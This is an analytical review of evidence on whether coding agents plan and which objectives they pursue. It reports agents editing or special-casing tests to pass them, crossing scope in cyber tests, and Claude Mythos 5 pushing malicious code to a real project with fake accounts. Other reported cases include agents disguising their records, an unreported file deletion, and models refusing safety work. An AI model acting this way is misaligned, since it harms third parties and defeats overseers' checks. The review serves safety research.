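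Larger models generally, but not always, do better in these studies. Hanna and Ameisen found that forward planning improves earlier than backward planning as models grow, and that planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters. Maar and colleagues found some planning from 1 billion parameters up, with stronger effects in larger models and after instruction tuning. Ma and Rui's probes also did better on larger models, but their 27-billion-parameter model used the rhyme at the line break, while their 70-billion-parameter model did not.

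### From a word to a repair

Backward planning has part of the structure that Carlsmith's condition requires, because an early representation of an outcome causes the model to choose steps that lead to it. If a coding agent planned a repair this way, its representation of the fix would cause it to open a particular file or write a particular test first. The text experiments also refute one general argument for the pattern-completion reading, that a model trained to predict the next word can't look further ahead.

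But planning a word is much easier than planning a repair. A model that has settled on "rabbit" can bring that outcome about by writing it. A repair works only if the program responds as the agent expects, so planning one takes a world model, while planning a rhyme takes knowledge of sounds and phrases. The distances are also very different. A line of verse is about eight tokens long and nothing interrupts it, whereas a repair can take dozens of steps, with new output from the computer after each one. (An agent can write its intentions down along the way, so its activations may need to carry a plan only from one note to the next.)

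Planning in one task also does not imply planning in another. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B uses different parts of the network to plan rhymes and answers to questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise concluded that models learn planning piecemeal, for tasks that are common or important in training. Researchers therefore have to test for planning in software repair directly. They could take two runs on the same bug that end in different fixes, and copy activations from one to the other before either agent has edited anything. If the agent receiving them then read different files and wrote different tests on its way to the other fix, that would be backward planning of a repair.

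Training gives some reason to expect coding agents to plan more than these text models do. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model learning from existing text is given the correct next word even if it failed to prepare for it, so poor planning does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Developers use reinforcement learning to train many coding agents on long tasks, where a bad early step can spoil everything after it.

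## What objective the agents pursue

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a coding agent for passing tests, whereas the user wants a bug fixed. The planning condition requires an agent to pursue an objective, and at least three objectives could explain a coding agent's behavior: fulfilling the user's request, getting the tests to pass, or finishing a repair routine learned in training. In the nanops.py repair, all three predict the same nine steps, because a correct patch satisfies the user, passes the tests and completes the routine.

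Finishing a routine hardly counts as an objective, though. By that standard, a ball rolling downhill would have the objective of reaching the bottom. Carlsmith treats objectives as criteria for rating outcomes, so an agent that has one should change its actions when those actions stop serving the objective. Psychologists separate goals from habits similarly. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food is pursuing a goal if it stops pressing once the food loses its value, and acting from habit if it carries on.

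### Effort compared with ability

An agent can fail at a goal because it isn't really pursuing it or because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best − random)

Here "actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average from random actions, and "best" is what the model would average if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and they would average 18 cm if the model fully used its measuring ability. Its score is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about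 0.67.

To estimate the best result, Everitt and colleagues had each model measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Most models scored below 1, including on tasks with no more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring scores up to 1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were stacking blocks, so their scores are weak evidence about current coding agents. The method would transfer to coding agents, though. An agent that can write a good test when asked, but doesn't write one during a repair, would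 score below 1 on the repair.

A low score doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only progress towards the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early in the tower-building task may be making little effort, or it may be trying to keep its answer short.

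Persistence is ambiguous too. In another task, a tower fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that rebuilt more mostly had higher goal-directedness scores. But weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over, and counting measurements doesn't distinguish this from determination. A similar count would have given Devstral a high persistence score for its 183 failed replacements.

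### How far behaviour reveals a goal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer could learn from watching an agent that plans. They assume that the agent has a world model that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in a familiar setting, and that the agent picks the action it expects to work best.

In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A works for everyone and B works for half. Suppose all patients then start taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at the new level, so the system's estimates for them could be anything. Across all patients, it could estimate that A works for between 40% and 100% and B for between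 20% and 80%, so its estimates could put A anywhere from 80 percentage points better than B to 40 points worse. An observer who had watched every earlier decision still couldn't rule out either choice.

Watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of objectives it could be pursuing. If the agent learns only that something has changed, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

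So far we have assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted a proxy, meaning a goal that went along with the intended one during training. Suppose the medical system has its own measure of health, and we know only that this measure agrees with a real success at least 90% of the time. A could then seem up to 64 points worse than B, up from the earlier limit of 40. If we know of no connection between the proxy and real success, we can't use the observations to predict what the system will choose in the new setting.

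A passing test suite is a natural proxy for fulfilling the request given to a coding agent. In most recorded runs, code that passes the tests also fulfills the request, so those runs can't show which goal the agent will pursue when the two conflict. The theorem assumes a world model, so it can't help decide whether coding agents plan, but it does explain why researchers have to create such conflicts on purpose.

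### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The researchers told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

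GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on short, self-contained programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, so a low rate may reflect a lack of ability to cheat rather than loyalty to the user. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural measures in general have this limitation, since failure to reach a goal may only reflect a lack of ability.

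On the altered SWE-bench tasks, it is more accurate to predict that GPT-5 will get the tests to pass than that it will do what the user asked. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, returned a different answer the second time it received the same input, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. These last three methods comply with the ban on editing tests but defeat its purpose. When one way to a result is off limits, we would expect an agent that plans to find another, and none of these methods is part of the usual repair routine.

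But the variety of methods differed between developers. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks, whereas the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs, which looks more like a habit.

On the shorter problems, small changes to the instructions had large effects on how often the agents cheated. When the prompt included only instructions to write a correct function and leave the tests unmodified, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Adding an instruction to stop and report flawed tests cut the rates to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. An agent determined to pass the tests by any means would not have stopped so readily. Perhaps GPT-5 misjudged what the user cared about when the prompt was looser. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, a similarly strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only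 from 66% to 54%, so misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation.

Those agents also had no option to quit. The harness reported each failure to them and asked for another attempt, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5 may have been aiming to end the task acceptably, with cheating as the best way to do that until it could use the flag. On the pattern-completion reading, the flag was just another familiar way to finish.

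### Cheating as a habit

A training process that rewards passing tests also rewards any cheat that passes them. A model could learn to special-case a difficult test the way it learns to close a bracket, without predicting what doing so will achieve. To distinguish this from planning, researchers could make a cheat worthless, as the psychologists did with the rat's food, and see whether the model still uses it.

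*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, when agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

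Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. This is good evidence of imitation, because an agent that wanted its work accepted should have avoided a method that had just failed. The evidence isn't decisive, since some agents may have expected their own version to be accepted. Outcomes also seem to have influenced the agents, as only 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

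Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a fresh problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The agents may have been forming a habit, or they may equally have made a sensible inference, having learned that the people or programs judging their work let cheats through.

### How often current agents cheat

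Many of the newest models cheat much less than GPT-5 did in 2025, although the tests differ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

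The range is so wide, with one developer's models at 8.0% and 62.8%, that coding agents probably don't all share one objective. In these scenarios, the request and its implied limits predict what GPT-6.2 Astra does in almost every run, but fail to predict what Gemini 3.8 Flash does in most runs.

One can't tell from the rates what the cheating agents were trying to achieve, because Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating whether it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The agent did what the request literally said and ignored what any colleague would have taken for granted, but it wasn't gaming a test.

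Reports from ordinary use suggest that agents go beyond what the user wanted more often than they game tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.2% as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users may overlook a rigged test more easily than a deleted file. Still, an agent that does more than the user wanted isn't obviously trying to pass tests. It may be misjudging the request or following a longer routine than the job needs.

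A low cheating rate in one kind of task may not carry over to another. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as GPT-6.2 Astra. During simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

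### When the intended route is closed

Cybersecurity tests are useful here because they give an agent a definite goal and many possible ways to reach it. The agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data called a flag. It issues commands and reads the results, much as it does in software repair.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 such tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning and in 8.5% under the strictest warning. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up published solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test. Models may have changed their means while pursuing the same end. But the mix would also shift without any model changing its method if the warning stopped the models that search the web and had no effect on the ones that probe. Neither a wish to obey nor a wish to avoid disqualification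 explains why four models cheated more when warned.

Models can also notice a rule and break it anyway. AISI tested five frontier models without prompting any of them to cheat, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself. So misreading the task was not the only reason these models cheated, and the flag influenced their choice more than what they wrote about the rule.

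The most serious evidence comes from an AISI test in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

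The intended route to the flag was closed, so the test unintentionally resembled ImpossibleBench, whose tasks are impossible by design. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more creative and more transgressive attempts.

On the planning reading, this is how an agent with an objective behaves when it meets an obstacle. A fake account helps retrieve a flag only if it makes a particular person more likely to accept a piece of code, and that code then helps the agent reach the flag. These steps seem to be connected only by an expectation of how each would help, including how a person would react. Opponents of this reading reply that people have written a great deal about attacks of this type, so a model could assemble one from familiar parts. That is possible, but the model would still have had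 to fit the parts to a real project and maintainer. It also took no such actions in 34 of the 43 runs, so whatever drove it to take them did not do so reliably.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people involved were part of the simulation. If it had sincerely believed this, its actions would reveal little about how it weighs a flag against harm to people. To test whether it did, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. They found that the model gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The model seems to have used the belief more to justify attacking than to decide whether to attack, so the flag predicts its choices better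 than its own stated judgement does.

An earlier group of incidents is weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Because the instructions were false, even a model whose objective included staying within its limits could have crossed them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

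In another incident, agents seem to have pursued an objective that nobody had given them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI agents, examined how about 700 OpenAI agents came to take part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to disguise their records, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Since there was no such check, they can't have been responding to anything the scorer did, which makes it more convincing that they were acting on an expectation.

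Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the AISI scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they did so because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being tested. Bellot and colleagues describe this problem. A model that always respects limits and one that respects them only when it suspects a test will act alike in every test they both recognise.

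### Unintended objectives

Carlsmith's condition doesn't require the agent to pursue the objective its developer or user intended. An agent that rigs a test because it expects that to make the test pass satisfies the condition just as much as one that repairs the code. Cheating may even be better evidence of planning, because an honest repair follows a path that appears many times in the training data, whereas an agent with no legitimate path has to find something else that works.

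The objective doesn't have to be hidden or lasting, either. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part. If these models carried a secret aim from task to task, it might have shown up in those tests. The cheating and the attacks fit a more ordinary explanation, in which an agent adopts a goal such as capturing a flag or passing a test when the task begins and pursues it too single-mindedly until the task ends. Carlsmith allows for objectives this short-lived.

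## Whether planning in one structured domain is enough

Nearly all the evidence that coding agents plan comes from tasks such as editing files, running programs and, occasionally, breaking into servers. A sceptic could accept this evidence and still doubt that it shows much about planning in other domains.

### What software makes easy

A repository is an unusually easy environment for an agent to work in. It contains text, which language models handle well, and an agent that forgets something can read the file again. When a program crashes, Python prints the type of error and the line where it happened. The agent can try an edit on a copy of the project in seconds and undo it with one command. Its model has also trained on vast numbers of earlier repairs, many of which include the bug report, the fix and the tests together.

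Each of these features can reduce what a planner has to do. An agent that can reread a file needs less memory, one that gets exact error messages needs less skill at diagnosis, and one that remembers similar repairs has less need to predict an edit's effects. The ability to undo actions may matter most, because an agent loses little by choosing a bad action it can reverse. Training is also easier because tests can score every practice attempt automatically. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that real environments may offer neither accurate simulators nor interactions that take few resources and can be reset, which makes exploring and improving much harder.

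An agent seeking power over people would have few of these advantages. If it wanted influence over a company, it couldn't look up the employees' intentions in a file, no error message would show where it had misjudged someone, and it couldn't regain lost trust by restoring a backup. The sceptic concludes that skill in repositories is evidence only of how agents perform there, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the kind of planning that the arguments about power-seeking require.

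Some earlier evidence weakens part of this objection. Claude Code and Codex fixed nearly as many bugs when researchers told them not to run any code, so they can't depend on error messages and quick trials as heavily as the sceptic suggests. But those were familiar Python bugs, so the agents still had the advantage of abundant training examples.

### A planner confined to a board

Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as a planner, so a system can meet his planning condition even if it can plan in only one narrow, highly structured domain. Go is more structured than any code repository. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can simulate moves for as long as time allows.

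Carlsmith deals with breadth in a separate condition, strategic awareness. A planner meets this condition if the models it uses to make plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it should be able to predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars don't meet it either because, as he understands it, they combine route-finding on a sparse map with short-term predictions about traffic.

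A coding agent that could plan only in repositories would meet the planning condition but lack strategic awareness. Carlsmith's argument wouldn't apply to it, because its model of the world would be too narrow, not because it couldn't plan.

The AlphaGo example refutes the claim that narrow planning isn't real planning, but it doesn't answer the objection that success in a forgiving domain is poor evidence of planning. We know AlphaGo plans because its programmers built in a search over possible moves, so it would be a planner even if it lost every game. Nobody wrote a search like that into a language model, so the case that a coding agent plans rests mostly on its behavior. The more forgiving the domain, the easier it is to explain that behavior without planning.

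Carlsmith's judgments fit this distinction. He counts MuZero, whose programmers supplied its search, as planning, but leaves open whether AlphaStar, the StarCraft player, plans. A coding agent is more like AlphaStar, so comparing it with AlphaGo does little to show that it plans.

Language models also differ from AlphaGo in a more worrying way. AlphaGo could not represent a programmer or an electricity bill, so it could never plan about anything beyond the board. A language model fixing a date parser also has knowledge of companies, computer hardware and human behaviour, and a current one could discuss Carlsmith's two test questions at length. But it might not use that knowledge when it plans. Carlsmith makes this point about systems like GPT-3, which would need to use their models of the world in planning to qualify.

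There is some evidence that the connection can exist. When Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting its code, its scheme depended on how the maintainer would react. But the studies of planned rhymes suggested that language models learn to plan one task at a time. Good performance in repositories is weaker evidence of planning than AlphaGo's source code is, but if coding agents do plan, there is less reason to expect their planning to stay in repositories than to expect AlphaGo's to stay in Go.

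### What competence requires an agent to know

The objection would be somewhat weaker if competence required a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design and training.

The proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that don't change over time. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by carrying out each step of a repair or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number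 of sub-goals in its longest series.

Competence means that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

To extract the model, an observer gives the agent carefully chosen goals and watches its first action. Suppose a test in a repository is flaky, which means that it sometimes fails even though the code hasn't changed, and that it fails 30% of the time. The observer wants to find this number without asking for it. The agent can succeed in either of two ways:

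- open file A, then run the test ten times and get at most k failures
- open file B, then run the test ten times and get more than k failures.

The first action commits the agent to one of these. When k is 2, the chance of at most two failures is 38%, so a fully competent agent opens file B. When k is 3, the chance of at most three failures is 65%, so it opens file A. The switch at k = 3 gives an estimate of 3/10, which is exactly right in this case. Repeating this for every action and possible result lets the observer reconstruct the environment's rules from the agent's choices alone.

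A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, so the estimate has an error. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each run of the test counts as two sub-goals and opening the file as one, so a goal with ten runs has a depth of 21. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.15. With 100 runs, or a depth of 201, it is at most 0.048. At that depth, the error is at most 0.145 even for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9). So an agent that is often wrong must still have a good model if it can handle very long goals.

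The bound is zero when a result is certain or impossible, and many results in software are close to one or the other. It is least informative about rare events, because the method may treat a small probability as zero. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing about rare events.

No such result holds for agents that only pursue one-step goals. To reach a goal with its next action, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would choose command A over command B whether they worked 90% and 10% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent put no useful limit on any of these probabilities. Such an agent could have only a list of the best next command for each situation, which is close to the pattern-completion reading. Over several steps, the probabilities begin to matter because the agent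 has to compare whole courses of action.

The strictest assumption is that the agent is competent at every goal of the right depth, although the proof uses only a small subset of these goals. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound useless. The researchers could still recover the environment's rules with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. So good average performance may be enough, at least in a very small environment.

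Even if a coding agent met all the assumptions, the theorem would establish only part of the planning condition. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would apply equally to a huge lookup table that covered every goal, although looking up an entry involves no planning. Carlsmith might reply that such a table would behave like a planner whenever its goal changed, and that his condition requires only this behaviour. But his argument would then rest on the agent's behaviour, and the theorem would add little.

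### How well coding agents fit the theorem

Coding agents break two of the original assumptions, because they see only part of the state and usually choose their words partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Its result requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two files would always get at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the test. The bound is also looser, so for the flaky test with 100 runs and δ = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

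The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. The goals in the proof allow so much time that, after the first action, the agent can do no better than act at random until the right situations happen to come up. It uses its knowledge only to choose that first action, and it can achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and real coding agents have limited time and money.

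The goals also have to refer to the true state of the environment, not to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same and the goals concerned only appearances, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the true state. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench set goals about the true state, because success depends on tests that the agent never sees. If a user asks an agent only to make the visible tests pass, the goal is about what the agent can observe, and Cifuentes leaves open how much such an agent would have to know.

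| Assumption | Do coding agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| A finite number of states | Yes, because a computer has finite storage |
| Every state is reachable from every other | Roughly, on an isolated copy with backups, but not after an action such as sending an email |
| Rules that don't change | Roughly, on an isolated copy, but less so on the live internet |
| The agent sees the whole state | No, but the extension doesn't need this |
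| The agent doesn't choose at random | Usually not, but the extension doesn't need this |
| Competence at a suitable range of multi-step goals | Unknown |

The biggest gap is in competence, because the theorem requires an agent to be competent at many different goals in the same environment, including odd ones like getting at most three failures in ten runs. A resolve rate of 70% or more shows that an agent is good at one type of goal, averaged over many repositories. Researchers could test for the broader competence directly by offering a coding agent choices like the one between files A and B. If its switching points matched the real probabilities, that would be evidence of a world model, and the evidence wouldn't depend on the agent's ability to state a forecast.

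The theorem is also a poor answer to the sceptic because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other. No mistake is then permanent, which is one of the advantages the sceptic says software provides. And the theorem guarantees a model only of the environment in which the agent is competent, so competence in repositories would not imply strategic awareness.

Richens and colleagues also give the sceptic two further points. If it isn't feasible to learn a domain's rules well enough to plan in it, no agent is guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there. And adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. An agent's model may predict that two things happen together without recording which causes the other. That is enough for any goal while the environment stays the same, but not once someone interferes with one of the two. Researchers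 therefore have to test the agents in unfamiliar environments to find out whether their abilities carry over.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, tests agents without several of the advantages they have in software. Its games are abstract and turn-based, played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The agent gets a list of legal actions but has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. It can use trial and error, but extra actions can lower its score, which compares the number of actions it uses on each completed level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100 means that the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

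In a first study, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python program that simulated each game, check it against what had happened so far, simplify it, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58 on the 25 public games. The agent planned explicitly, using a world model that anyone can read and run, but the study couldn't show which parts of the method mattered.

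*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) therefore compares four set-ups in experiments that ended in July. All four set-ups used Codex with files, a command line and Python.

- In the textual set-up, the agent had to keep a written description of how the game worked.
- In the executable set-up, it also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and code for planning with it.
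- The simplification set-up added regular requests to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- The verification set-up added a fixed format for the program and tools for checking it. These replayed every recorded action through the program and compared the predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell.

The table shows average scores on the 25 games. The GPT-5.6 Sol results come from a follow-up with a newer version of the harness, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

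| Model and reasoning setting | Textual | Executable | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

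The verification set-up always scored highest, but sometimes by less than a point, and in the main study it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the textual set-up. Writing a simulator without the checking tools lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both settings, perhaps because it took effort away from playing. A better model and more reasoning helped in every set-up. In the main study, the average score across the four set-ups rose from 34 at the weakest setting to 73 at the strongest.

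So the explicit world model was not the main reason for the agents' success. The strongest ones did nearly as well without having to build it, much as the stronger coding agents did without a stored to-do list. They may still have used a world model, because even the textual set-up required a description of the game's rules and let the agent write temporary simulations in Python at any time. Rodionov didn't include an agent that received no instructions about modelling the game, which would have been the most informative comparison for the planning condition.

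The number of actions is better evidence of planning. At its maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol in the textual set-up finished all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. With verification, it needed 7,758. An agent that only tried things and reacted to the results would be unlikely to use fewer actions than people, unless it already knew the games.

It might have known them, because the public games came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name, gave the games no identifying labels and cut off the internet, but a model could still recognise a game from the screen. (During early development, before Rodionov closed the loopholes, one agent apparently opened a second copy of a game to use as a free simulator. That is cheating, but it is also a sensible thing for a planner to want.)

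Some failed runs fit the pattern-completion reading. In a run that Rodionov later discarded because of a technical failure elsewhere in the batch, the agent spent 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. Rodionov also cites an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents applied ideas from a familiar game that didn't fit the new one, and others finished an early level without learning a rule they could use later. Each set-up played each game only once, so the results don't show how common such failures are in any particular game.

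### Games that the models had not seen

ARC-AGI-3 also has private games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on these games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol set the record. In September, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in an adapted harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

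*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% to the harness. The two harnesses differ in what they let the model keep. The standard one passes on only the notes the model chooses to write, while the adapted one preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work. These results would be weak evidence about the model if the harness had supplied the foresight, but neither change gives the model the rules of a game or searches for moves on its behalf.

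The same two changes had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard harness. Access to its old reasoning would help a planner much more than a system that reacted only to the current screen, because the planner would no longer have to rediscover the rules and rebuild its plan at every step. The harness seems to provide the coherence that Carlsmith requires, while the foresight comes from the model.

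Reasoning also seems to have replaced trial and error. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting for about $48,000, and 62.7% at the maximum setting for about $26,000. ARC Prize explains that more reasoning generally made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed the model turning games into compact sets of logical rules and using its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Like any other text an agent produces, the written rules might not have influenced what the model did, but it is hard to see how an agent could play unfamiliar games in so few actions without using something like them.

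These results are the best evidence against the claim that such systems succeed only where they have abundant examples and can retry without penalty. They don't show that planning learned in software transferred to the games, because the models may have learned to plan in each domain from different parts of their training.

The games also share some of software's structure. They show a clean grid, offer a small set of actions, and follow rules regular enough for a program to reproduce the screen exactly. A player can restart a level at any time, and recovering from a mistake takes only some extra actions. An agent trying to gain power over people would have to predict how they would respond, and it might get only one attempt before they shut it down.
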